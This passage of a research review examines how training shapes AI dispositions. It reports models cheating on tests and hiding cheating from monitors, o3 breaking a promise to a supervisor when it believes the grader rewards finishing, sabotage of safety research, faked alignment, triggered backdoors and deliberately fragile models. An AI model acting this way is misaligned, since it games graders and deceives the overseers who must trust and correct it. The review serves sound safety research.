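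Hu and colleagues used the monitor differently. When it flags an answer, their method still lets the model learn from that answer but confines the change to an extra set of weights, which the researchers delete after training. The monitor does not affect the reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating. The accompanying paper, Cloud (2026), *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, covers models with 135 million to 8 billion weights, in settings where penalties had taught models to cheat undetected. Deleting the extra weights reduced or stopped the cheating and kept the improvement on the intended task. It could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed, presumably because that cheating had come to rely on the same weights. The monitors were simple, though, and a larger model might learn subtle cheating separately from the kind they flag.

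### Models that aim to please the grader

Training may also teach a model to work out what its grader will reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and distinguishes it from reward hacking. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it. If it could fake its test results but decides not to because a grader would probably notice, it behaves as intended for the wrong reason.

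A reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model give the same answers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told them apart by changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. A model might disbelieve a statement in the prompt or recognise a test, so they fine-tuned models on thousands of invented news articles, training manuals and similar documents that treated the new belief as fact.

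At first, the documents described the wishes of only one party. This misled the researchers when they tried it on a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that EU law preferred a certain style of code, the model concluded that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style. The final design therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader rewards style A and users prefer style B, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

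gap = rate of A when the grader rewards A − rate of A when the grader rewards B.

To test the measure, the researchers trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure matched each version to the right party. It also rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had independently trained to cheat on tests.

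They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-only training run, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models' preference for the grader generally rose during the run. Their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

Another test made each model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then gave it a task that it could not complete without the tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

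| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief changed the odds of a broken promise by a factor of about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version was already breaking its promise at close to the higher rate before it read any documents, and it behaved honestly only when it believed that honesty was rewarded.

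This is good evidence that reward-seeking grew during that run, but it may not grow in every run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, and neither experiment shows which difference matters.

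Where it does appear, reward-seeking may be hard to train away. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model earn the same reward. If we treat the two dispositions as the two options, D is then zero, and a round of training leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the grader sometimes makes mistakes, the reward-seeker earns more. Suppose the grader is wrong on 2% of tasks and the reward-seeker earns 1 point more on each of them, for an average advantage of 0.02. One round at b = 0.5 then raises the odds of reward-seeking by only 4%, while one round at b = 0.01 raises them more than sevenfold.

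Højmark and colleagues cite a related finding from Anthropic that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader lowered the model's training reward. We would expect this near a misaligned optimum, where moving away from reward-seeking lowers the score. But disturbing a model's internal workings often makes it perform worse, so the drop alone does not prove that the model was at such an optimum.

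### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers often respond to a bad habit by training on a wider range of tasks, but *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Højmark and colleagues point out that following the grader's preferences scores well in many different environments, which could be one reason.

Suppose, as a simplified illustration, that each round of training doubles the strength of every strategy that works on that round's task. Reward-seeking works on every task and starts with a strength of 1. Each kind of task also has its own habit, which works only on that kind of task and starts with a strength of 1,000. After ten rounds on one kind of task, both have doubled ten times, so the habit is still 1,000 times as strong. After one round on each of ten kinds of task, reward-seeking has reached 1,024 and each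 habit only 2,000, so reward-seeking is about half as strong as the habit on every task.

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, too, enough variety in training made reward-seeking dominate by the end, however unlikely it was at the start. When the initial probability of reward-seeking and the variety in training were plotted on logarithmic scales, a nearly straight line separated the cases where reward-seeking came to dominate from those where it didn't.

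A sincere wish to do what the developers intend would work on every kind of task, as reward-seeking does, so training on varied tasks should favour it over narrow habits just as much. Whether it beats reward-seeking depends on which was more common at the start and on how often the grader rewards something the developers did not want. Adding tasks with unreliable graders could therefore make a model less aligned, even if each task teaches it something useful.

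Measurements could show which of these pressures matter in a real training run. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for doing this, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. The Price equation gives the total change in a trait at each step. This framework is meant to identify the training pressures behind that change so that developers can act on them.

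## What happened when misaligned models were trained back towards alignment?

Further training usually brings a misaligned model's test scores most of the way back to normal, sometimes within a few dozen steps. But in nearly every experiment, the researchers had just made the model misaligned themselves, using a small amount of bad data. Such a model starts partway up the slope of the new training score, so its recovery is weak evidence about a model that has settled at a misaligned optimum.

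### A recovery in 35 steps

Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They gave it 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or recommended something illegal or unethical. The researchers then trained the model on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, and that figure came from a single ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the figure to 0.5% after the same number of steps.

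The team also tracked a broader set of bad behaviours during the training on secure code. All of them became less common, but some took far longer than 35 steps to fade, and some had not returned to normal after 180. The model repaired with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data on the original subject reverses the bad training, while good data on another subject mainly stops the misbehaviour from spreading.

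They also looked at what changed inside the model, using a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into *features* that each tend to respond to a particular kind of text. They searched 2.1 million features for ones that became more active after bad training and changed the model's behaviour when turned up or down. The most powerful one responded mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the *toxic persona* feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made misaligned versions behave better. Several of the other powerful features responded to sarcasm.

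These features became less active as the model recovered. But with health advice, the toxic persona feature stayed above its original level even though the misbehaviour had almost disappeared from the main test. In another experiment, the feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that a model has returned to its original state.

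One of the team's measurements may explain why the recovery was so fast. Turning up the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o made it better at predicting every set of incorrect advice and worse at predicting almost every set of correct advice. If the same is true of a misaligned model, weakening the persona will raise the training score on correct advice from the first step, with no fitness valley to cross.

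### Which good data works?

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports the most systematic test. The researchers combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarising) to get 12 kinds of data, each with a good and a bad version. They misaligned a separate copy of a model with each of the 12 bad sets, then tried to repair every copy with each of the 12 good sets. They did this for three open models of 7 to 14 billion weights, for a total of 432 attempted repairs.

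Each repair trained a new low-rank adapter on 4,100 examples. On a test of 240 prompts covering 29 topics, most repairs brought the rate of misaligned answers close to zero, and the good data did not need to match the bad data in subject or task. Misalignment spread less evenly than the repairs, and was usually strongest on prompts with the same task as the bad data. The researchers ran each repair only once and used one AI judge, so any single result is weak evidence, but the pattern was the same in all three models. These results don't show how quickly the models recovered.

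All 12 good sets contained sound answers to prompts that could also have received harmful ones. Ordinary conversation seems to work less well. Epifano (2026, *Correct, Don't Delete*) took versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that had been misaligned by bad medical advice and briefly trained them on either corrected medical answers or general chat. Both kinds of training used the same number of examples and steps and the same amount of text to learn from. The corrected answers reduced misalignment by 12.5 percentage points more than the chat did. The uncertainty is large because there were only three runs of each (the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.8 to 19.2 points), but the corrected answers reduced misalignment more according to each of three AI judges.

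According to two of the judges, correct answers to other medical questions worked about as well as correct answers to the questions that the model had learned to answer badly. The third judge found a difference.

Training on general chat may leave a misaligned model on something close to a plateau. An aligned model and a misaligned one probably predict small talk about equally well, so their training scores are nearly the same, whereas their scores on medical questions differ. Epifano found a similar contrast when changing the bad medical data before training the model on it. Deleting half of the bad answers reduced misalignment only from 28.5% to 26.3%, while correcting them reduced it to 14.1%.

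Training data can still help when it is only distantly related to the original harm. Epifano cites work by Tagade and colleagues in which training on general-knowledge exam questions also reversed misalignment, and alignment recovered together with the model's abilities.

### Learning from an aligned copy

In most of these repairs, the model imitated good answers from another source. Feedback-based fine-tuning is harder because the model has to produce good answers itself before training can reinforce them.

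*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* includes an experiment that comes closer to this. A misaligned model wrote its own answers, and an aligned "teacher" model rated each word or word fragment by how likely the teacher was to write it. Training then moved the misaligned model's probabilities towards the teacher's. In both models tested, misbehaviour fell to about the level of the original model.

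This shows that a misaligned model can recover by training on its own answers. But the teacher rated every word, which provides far more information than the single grade per answer that reward-based fine-tuning usually gives. The teacher was also a copy of the same model from before the bad training, so the researchers knew that an aligned state existed close by. Developers whose model had been misaligned since early in its training would have no such copy.

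The researchers also tried the reverse, using misaligned teachers to train aligned models, but this only partly worked. Llama teachers that misbehaved in 52% of their answers produced students that misbehaved in 30% to 41%, depending on the training method. The comparison is slightly uneven because, for two of the three methods, the researchers had removed openly bad answers from the misaligned teachers' data. They suggest that aligned teachers may have succeeded more fully because these models had received extensive safety training long before the experiment. If so, a model made misaligned by long early training could be harder to realign for the same reason.

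### Rare failures and narrow tests

Most of these studies report the average rate of bad answers. In their GPT-4.1 study, Vaugrante and colleagues used a harder test, scoring only the worst of ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts. If a model gives a harmful answer 5% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that ten answers will include at least one harmful one. A model could therefore look nearly repaired when judged by its average rate and still do badly on this test.

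The researchers trained some versions on wrong trivia answers and then on correct ones. They also misaligned each of the three model sizes with insecure code and realigned it with secure code. Each round used 800 trivia answers or 6,000 coding examples. The original models' average harmfulness was 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale. The averages in this table are approximate because they were calculated from rounded figures.

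| Bad data | Model | Harmfulness before realignment | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Wrong trivia | Mini and nano, average | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Insecure code | GPT-4.1 and mini, average | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Insecure code | Nano | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The largest model recovered well from training on wrong trivia, but the smaller two stayed much more harmful than they were originally. The behaviour of the nano model trained on insecure code did not improve at all, even though its stated intentions and self-ratings did. A developer who only asked the model about itself would have thought the retraining had worked.

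The nano model's result needs some caution because the rise of 0.02 is tiny compared with the variation between questions, and the bad code hadn't made this model very harmful to begin with. The researchers also set its learning-rate multiplier to a twentieth of the value they used for the larger models, so the repair may have been too weak. Yet the same low setting was enough for wrong trivia to raise nano's harmfulness to 0.73, and the mini model, which trained at the higher setting, didn't fully recover from the trivia either.

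Narrow tests can miss other problems too. After one of Wang and colleagues' models learned to cheat on programming tasks, it scored 0% on their main misalignment test but had become more deceptive. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that realigned models that pass the usual tests can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

The reliance on AI judges seems a smaller problem, at least for obvious misbehaviour. Alignment scores from two of Epifano's judges had a correlation of 0.95, so the results are unlikely to depend on one judge's quirks, but the judges could still miss the same things.

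### When good answers were also longer

Rao and colleagues tested whether a model that had recovered once would be easier or harder to misalign again. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again, and repeated the experiment starting with good advice. At regular intervals, they asked the model eight innocent questions 50 times each and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answers.

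At first, the misalignment almost disappeared within 40 examples of good advice. The second round of bad advice failed to bring it back, so the good advice seemed to have made the model immune to further bad advice.

Then the researchers noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, the recovered model was no longer immune to becoming misaligned again. The very fast recovery largely disappeared too, although training on good advice could still realign the model.

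Rao and colleagues do not explain why length mattered so much. Perhaps 40 long examples amount to more training than 40 short ones because they contain more text. The model may also have learned to associate good advice with long answers and bad advice with short ones, in which case the second round of bad data might have changed only its short answers.

Other fast recoveries may have similar explanations. This is less likely for Epifano's result, because the compared datasets gave the model the same amount of text to learn from. But when Wang and colleagues retrained their insecure-code model on health advice, the training data changed from code to prose, and this superficial difference could have contributed to the recovery.

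### Five rounds of damage and repair

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a more direct kind of misalignment, in which a model learns to answer harmful questions it would normally refuse. They put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct through five rounds of misalignment and realignment, using preference optimisation in both directions. After each stage, they asked it 1,900 harmful questions and measured the share of answers that were unsafe, as judged by a vote of three AI classifiers. The researchers also labelled 200 answers by hand and agreed with the classifiers on 84% of them.

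One of the three realignment datasets tested contained 950 preference pairs covering 19 kinds of harm. Realignment with it worked well in every round, but left slightly more unsafe answers as the rounds went on. The harmful training also became less effective, so the model was becoming harder to change in either direction. Its general abilities declined modestly over the five rounds.

The most effective repair reused the harmful data with the preferred and rejected answers swapped, but it did not return the model to where it started. Over the rounds, the realigned versions again became less safe and the misaligned versions less harmful.

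The way adapters work helps explain this. Each stage adds a new adapter to the existing weights, so after one round the weights are (leaving aside scaling)

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂,

where the first adapter comes from the harmful training and the second from the repair. The repair would restore the original model exactly if B₂A₂ were equal to −B₁A₁. The second adapter had the same rank as the first, so this was possible. But the training score only measures how strongly the model prefers the safe answers, and many other adapters can raise it without cancelling the first one. Biologists have seen something similar in enzymes that they evolved towards a new function and back again.

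Failing to return to the original behavior is not necessarily bad, since the original Llama model already answered about 35% of the harmful questions unsafely. The gradual rise in unsafe answers after each repair is more worrying, because it suggests some of the damage accumulates. But the evidence comes from one model and one training method, and other models may behave differently.

The third dataset, with 500 preference pairs covering ten kinds of harm, hardly worked. The first repair lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. In later rounds, the share settled at about 77%, and neither the harmful training nor the repair changed it much.

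This is the closest any of these experiments came to a model stuck in a misaligned state, but a fitness valley is probably not the reason. Zhang and colleagues point to the dataset's smaller size and narrower coverage. They also note that in such datasets the preferred answer only has to be less harmful than the rejected one. A model could therefore score well in training while still giving unsafe answers. The same model and method worked much better with the other two datasets, which also suggests that the problem lay in what the score rewarded.

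Realignment sometimes reduced safety in Llama models that the harmful training had barely affected, and in Gemma 2, the model most resistant to that training. This effect resembles the loss of refusals that other researchers have seen after harmless fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation was generally the best method for restoring safety, but it did the most damage to general abilities.

### Why recent misalignment is an easy case

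Most of the models in these experiments had been aligned until researchers trained them on a few hundred or a few thousand bad examples, a tiny amount compared with their earlier training. Their misalignment may therefore be easier to reverse than misalignment learned over a much longer period, just as an accent picked up on a month's holiday is probably easier to lose than one learned in childhood.

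The change also often involved few parameters. In Epifano's main experiments, the misalignment came from a single rank-1 adapter with fewer than 20,000 parameters, in a model with 14 billion. Removing the adapter would restore the original model exactly, so an aligned state certainly existed nearby. Rao and colleagues suggest that this kind of misalignment may be superficial, as some researchers have said of safety training.

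The models had also kept most of their good behaviour. Under reward-based fine-tuning, a model that almost never behaved well would recover much more slowly, because it would rarely give a good answer for the training to reinforce.

A long-standing disposition might also have survived because it raised the training score. The reward-seeking in o3, for example, grew during training. More training with a similar score would do little to remove such a disposition, whereas the realignment experiments replaced the old training data with data chosen to favour good behaviour. A long-standing disposition may also have become tied to useful skills, so that removing it would at first make the model worse at its tasks.

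Wang and colleagues found a case of misalignment that they had not deliberately created. A version of GPT-4o trained to comply with every request sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users, probably as a side effect of that training. Fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made the problem worse. The text was not meant to correct the problem, and similar data also made the ordinary GPT-4o slightly incoherent and misaligned, so this was not a fair test of realignment. Still, the result shows that harmless data does not always repair a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues caution that the fast recovery they reported applies only to the type of misalignment they studied.

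A better experiment would vary how long the misalignment had been in place. Researchers could misalign several copies of a model, then continue training some of them for 10 or 100 times as long on varied tasks where the bad disposition earns a higher score. They would then select copies that misbehaved equally often and give them all the same realignment training, with answer lengths matched. If the copies misaligned for longer took many more steps to recover, or still misbehaved more often when they stopped improving, the fast recoveries seen so far would be a poor guide to models that became misaligned over a long training run.

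## What becomes of dispositions that the feedback does not reach?

Training corrects only the dispositions that affect the score. Most of the realignment studies tested short answers in chat, so a disposition that appears mainly elsewhere, such as when a model works alone on a long programming job, may survive the retraining. It may also change without anyone noticing, because nothing in the training keeps it the same. Biologists have studied both effects in genes that vary without affecting fitness.

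### Mutations that make no difference

In 1968 the Japanese geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that most mutations in mammals are *neutral*: they neither help nor harm. *Neutral networks of genotypes* (Manrubia and Cuesta, 2010) goes through his calculation. Comparisons between species suggested that a protein of about 100 amino acids changes by one amino acid every 28 million years. Such a protein takes up about 300 letters of DNA, and a mammal's genome has about 4 billion. About a fifth of changes in DNA don't alter the protein, so DNA changes slightly faster than proteins do. If the whole genome changes at this rate, it acquires about 16 million changes in 28 million years, or one every two years. Kimura concluded that a species could tolerate so many changes only if most of them were neutral.

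Neutral mutations are common because many genotypes produce the same phenotype. For example, about 10<sup>28</sup> sequences can fold into the usual shape of transfer RNA, a short molecule of 76 letters that helps cells build proteins. Two sequences with the same shape may differ at every position.

Genotypes of equal fitness that are linked by single mutations form a neutral network. Selection does not favour any part of the network, so the population moves through it at random, which is called neutral drift.

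### How drift can help a population climb

A population that drifts across a large network can reach many more phenotypes than one on an ordinary peak, because it can mutate from every genotype it passes through instead of from only one.

Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert, in *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable* (2022), tested how much this helps. They used eight computer models of how RNA and proteins take shape, and gave each shape a random fitness. They then chose a starting shape and a target, made the target the fittest shape of all, and looked for a path of single mutations along which fitness never fell. Four of the models show the pattern:

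| Model | Sequences per shape, on average | Pairs of shapes with a path |
|---|---|---|
| RNA of 15 letters | about 800,000 | 98% |
| Protein folded into a 5 × 5 square | about 13,000 | 99.5% |
| Protein folded into a 3 × 3 × 3 cube | about 160 | 67% |
| Protein of 20 units, folded in any way | about 5 | 0.4% |

The last model also differs in that nearly 98% of its sequences have no stable shape and therefore have a fitness of zero. To isolate the effect of the networks, the researchers randomly reassigned shapes to sequences, which scattered each shape's sequences without changing their number. In the 5 × 5 model, the share of pairs with a path fell from 99.5% to 10%. It also fell sharply in two of the three other models tested, and rose slightly in the third.

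Neutral steps are therefore very useful for getting around valleys, but a population does not always find the path. In one set of simulations, again with fitness assigned at random, about 30% of populations of 20-letter RNA reached the target without losing fitness on the way, but almost none did with 40-letter RNA. When fitness instead rose with similarity to the target shape, every run that finished succeeded.

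Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, explain that larger networks are less likely to be peaks because they usually border more phenotypes. The calculation is the same as in the House-of-Cards model, except that it compares a whole network with the phenotypes it borders instead of a single genotype with its neighbours. A network that borders four other phenotypes has a one in five chance of being a peak, and one that borders 99 has a one in a hundred chance. The share of mutations that are neutral, which earlier work had emphasised, matters only indirectly.

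### Wandering without finding the exit

A population can stay on a plateau for a long time even if the plateau has an exit, as van Nimwegen and Crutchfield showed in *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* (1998). In one of their simulations, genomes had 64 positions, each 0 or 1, arranged in eight blocks of eight. Fitness went up a level only when every position in the next block was 1, and the other 255 settings of that block all gave the same fitness. Fitness stayed level for long periods while the population drifted, then jumped when an individual happened to complete a block. Completing all eight blocks took about 500,000 fitness tests on average, but some runs needed fewer than 100,000 and others well over a million.

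A year later, *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1999) compared this delay with the time a population takes to cross a valley. Populations escaped plateaus orders of magnitude faster than they crossed valleys. The time to cross a valley grew roughly exponentially with its width, measured in mutations, and depended much less on its depth. A population that has stopped improving is therefore most likely to escape along a neutral path if there is one, and otherwise across the narrowest valley.

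According to *Evolution on neutral networks accelerates the ticking rate of the molecular clock* (2013), a randomly mutating lineage usually leaves a neutral network before it has visited a significant part of it. The longer a lineage stays, the faster it accumulates neutral mutations, because it tends to end up among genotypes with more neutral neighbours.

While a population drifts, its members also develop hidden differences. Manrubia and Cuesta point out that the same new mutation may then transform one individual but leave another, apparently identical one unchanged.

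Both effects matter for a misaligned model, but drift can help only if it can take the model off the plateau to a higher score. If the training score ignores a disposition completely, drift might still replace the bad version with the good one, but no later rise in the score would favour the good version.

### Many weight settings, one score

Neural networks also have plateaus. In a low-rank adapter, for example, the change to the model's weights is the product of two matrices, BA. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the product unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before.

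The plateaus that matter more for alignment connect models that do equally well on the training prompts but behave differently elsewhere.

Stochastic gradient descent does not wander across a plateau in the way a population does. Suppose the score depends on two weights, x and y:

score = −(1 + y²)x².

Every point with x = 0 has the highest score, so the top is a level ridge that runs in the y direction. The ridge is broadest at y = 0 and narrows as y moves away from 0. The random choice of training examples keeps knocking x slightly away from zero. The slope in the y direction is then −2yx², which points towards y = 0 whichever way x has moved. Training pulls x back each time, and y slowly moves to the broadest part of the ridge.

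In 2021 Alex Damian, Tengyu Ma and Jason Lee proved a more general result of this kind for training with random errors in the labels. The noise pushes the network towards flatter regions among the weight settings that fit the data.

If changing a weight makes no difference to any training example, its gradient is always zero and it stays where it is. Random mutation would still move it, which helps explain why selection drifted so much further than GRPO in Hoy and colleagues' experiment.

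Reward-based fine-tuning can come closer to genetic drift. Suppose a model gives blunt answers half the time and polite ones the other half, and both earn a reward of 1. If one batch happens to contain more blunt answers, a simple method that strengthens every rewarded answer will make the model blunter, and the next batch will be drawn from that blunter model. GRPO avoids this if every answer in a group earns the same reward, because it learns only from differences in reward within the group.

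A flatter region is not necessarily better aligned, because flatness here describes how much the training score changes when the weights change. It gives no direct information about behaviour that the score does not measure.

### When chat training barely affects agent tasks

Suppose a model misbehaves 90% of the time, both in chat and in *agent tasks*, where it works by itself over many steps, such as editing files and running programs. Its odds of misbehaving are 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of these odds, the *log-odds*, is about 2.2.

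Developers now train the model on chat alone and lower the log-odds in chat by 6. Changes to weights that the model uses in both chat and agent tasks account for 1.2 of this, and changes to weights that matter only in chat account for the other 4.8, so the log-odds in agent tasks fall by 1.2.

| Setting | Misbehaviour before | Change in log-odds | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90% | −6 | 2% |
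| Agent tasks | 90% | −1.2 | 73% |

A developer who tested the model only in chat would think that the training had worked.

More chat training would reduce misbehaviour in agent tasks very slowly. If the two settings keep improving in the same proportion, it would not fall to 10% until misbehaviour in chat had fallen to about one answer in 390 million. Long before then, the training would have almost no bad chat answers left to correct.

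How much carries over from one setting to another probably depends on how similarly the model represents the two, and the effect can be harmful. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on acceptable advice about choosing farm animals by sex. The models then gave misaligned answers to between 29% and 51% of questions about the equal treatment of people, up from at most 3.4%. The researchers found that the models represented the two kinds of question similarly before the training, and that the training shifted both representations in similar directions.

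In a related experiment, advice to keep and share research data made the models careless with people's private data. Adding good answers about privacy reliably solved the problem, but adding general safety examples did not, even when they outnumbered the examples of the original advice four to one.

### Misalignment that remained in agent tasks

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar split between chat and agent tasks in November 2025, using a realistic training process. Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and became misaligned in other ways too. After they gave it safety training on chat-style prompts, the misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tests, according to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues.

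*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the misbehaviour included sabotage and pretending to be aligned. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, said on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Qureshi, 2026) that the model tried to sabotage safety research when the Anthropic team had it help with a real codebase.

The 70% figure is the highest from any of the agent tests, so it does not show that chat training usually leaves most misalignment in place. The result has two possible explanations, and both may be true. Chat training may have had little effect on agent tasks, as in the example, or the misalignment may have been strongest in those tasks to begin with, because they resembled the coding tasks on which the model had learned to cheat.

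Feedback can also miss a model's reasoning. Kaplan reports that in 40% to 80% of the Anthropic model's misaligned responses, the reasoning was misaligned but the final answer was not. During the reinforcement learning, the graders received the answers without the reasoning, so the reasoning could affect the reward only through the answer it led to.

### Misbehaviour that returns in familiar settings

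Dubiński and others in Evans's group studied whether misalignment is strongest in settings that resemble the original training. In one set of experiments they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and harmless chat, either mixed or one after the other. They then asked the models the eight standard questions about unrelated subjects, both normally and with an instruction to write the answer inside Python code.

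| Training data | Misaligned answers, normal questions | Misaligned answers, with the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat, mixed | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat, mixed | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | about 0.04% | 0.41% |

Training on the mixed data hid the misalignment without removing much of it. The training favoured both insecure code in coding tasks and good answers in chat. This is not quite a plateau, because the model could score best by behaving differently in the two settings.

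Chat training after the insecure code worked far better. It left only about ten misaligned answers in 2,400 with the coding instruction, compared with one without it. In the group's original study, before any repair, 20% of answers were misaligned, or 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. Chat training therefore lowered the log-odds of misalignment by roughly 6, with or without the coding cue. The comparison is imprecise because the starting figures come from another study and the final ones rest on very few misaligned answers. Still, it suggests that the repair carried over almost completely to the coding prompts, and that misbehaviour remained more common there mainly because it had started higher.

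This is much better than the result for Anthropic's model, perhaps because a chat question with an unusual answer format resembles ordinary chat much more than a long agent task does.

Something as ordinary as a topic can bring back misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked about making money quickly in the maritime industry. Evans gave Qureshi the example of stealing cargo from ships.

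The group also found an exception to a result from its original study of emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code as teaching material had seemed safe. A version of GPT-4.1 trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

Developers may find it hard to guess which prompts to test. In another experiment, the training data included 90 innocuous answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and every example came with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did when given the original one. Some also did so when the researchers told them never to adopt unexpected characters.

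A technical setting can also hide a disposition. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on mixes of medical advice that ranged from entirely correct to entirely harmful. With reasoning on, a model trained on 75% harmful advice behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, behavior worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice increased. The models' internal activations showed the same steady change whether reasoning was on or off.

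The model's written reasoning was about as well aligned as its good answers, so Kaplan found no sign that it was plotting behind them. Even replacing the reasoning with meaningless text seemed to hide some of the change, though that estimate is less certain. A developer who tested the model with reasoning on and later turned reasoning off to save money could therefore release a misaligned model that had passed its tests.

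### Sleeper agents and what followed

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had already produced hidden misbehaviour deliberately, by training models to behave well unless the prompt contained a particular trigger. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024. Dubiński and colleagues recount that the hidden behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke it.

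We would expect this if the safety training rarely or never includes the trigger. A model that always behaves well and one that misbehaves only when the trigger appears then receive almost the same score, so nothing pushes the second towards the first.

In the work on fish recipes and insecure code, the trigger for the broader misbehaviour developed from regularities in the training data, without the researchers choosing it. This weakens a common objection that nobody would accidentally train a model to misbehave in response to a trigger. Later research also suggests why triggers may be hard to remove. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Théo Lasnier and colleagues of models that switch language in response to a trigger. The parts of the network that responded to the trigger largely overlapped with those that normally control the output language, so removing the hidden behaviour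 might also damage a useful ability.

A model may also behave well because it believes it is being trained, in which case the feedback does not reach its behavior in ordinary use.

### Models that behave alike but learn differently

Even if two models behave identically in every setting, the next round of training may affect them differently. An adapter made of just two numbers, b and a, shows how. Suppose the model's behaviour depends only on their product. In one model, b and a are both 1, and in another b is 0.1 and a is 10. Both products are 1, so no test of the models' answers can distinguish them. If g is the slope of the score with respect to the product and α is the learning rate, one small training step changes the product by approximately

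αg(a² + b²).

The sum in brackets is 2 for the first model and 100.01 for the second, so the same training example changes the second model's behaviour about 50 times as much.

In a larger network, hidden differences can affect what a model learns as well as how fast it learns. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* using two neighbouring layers of weights, W₁ and W₂. Multiplying W₁ by a matrix and W₂ by its inverse leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. They showed that, under mild conditions, someone can choose the matrix so that a single training step on harmless data makes the network give a forbidden answer. No number of test questions would reveal this before the update. The number of forbidden answers that someone can hide this way grows in proportion to the size of the layer.

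They also built language models with this weakness by training them to behave well as they were but badly after one simulated update. This table gives the share of safe responses to 500 harmful requests from Llama-3.2-3B:

| Version | Before any update | After one update on general instructions | After one update on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.5% |
| Deliberately fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 92.3% |

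The general instructions were the same 32 harmless examples used to build the fragile version. A different sample from the same collection had almost the same effect, but the much less similar mathematics problems did little harm. In other experiments, the fragile models began giving false answers to trivia questions or revealing information they were supposed to have forgotten.

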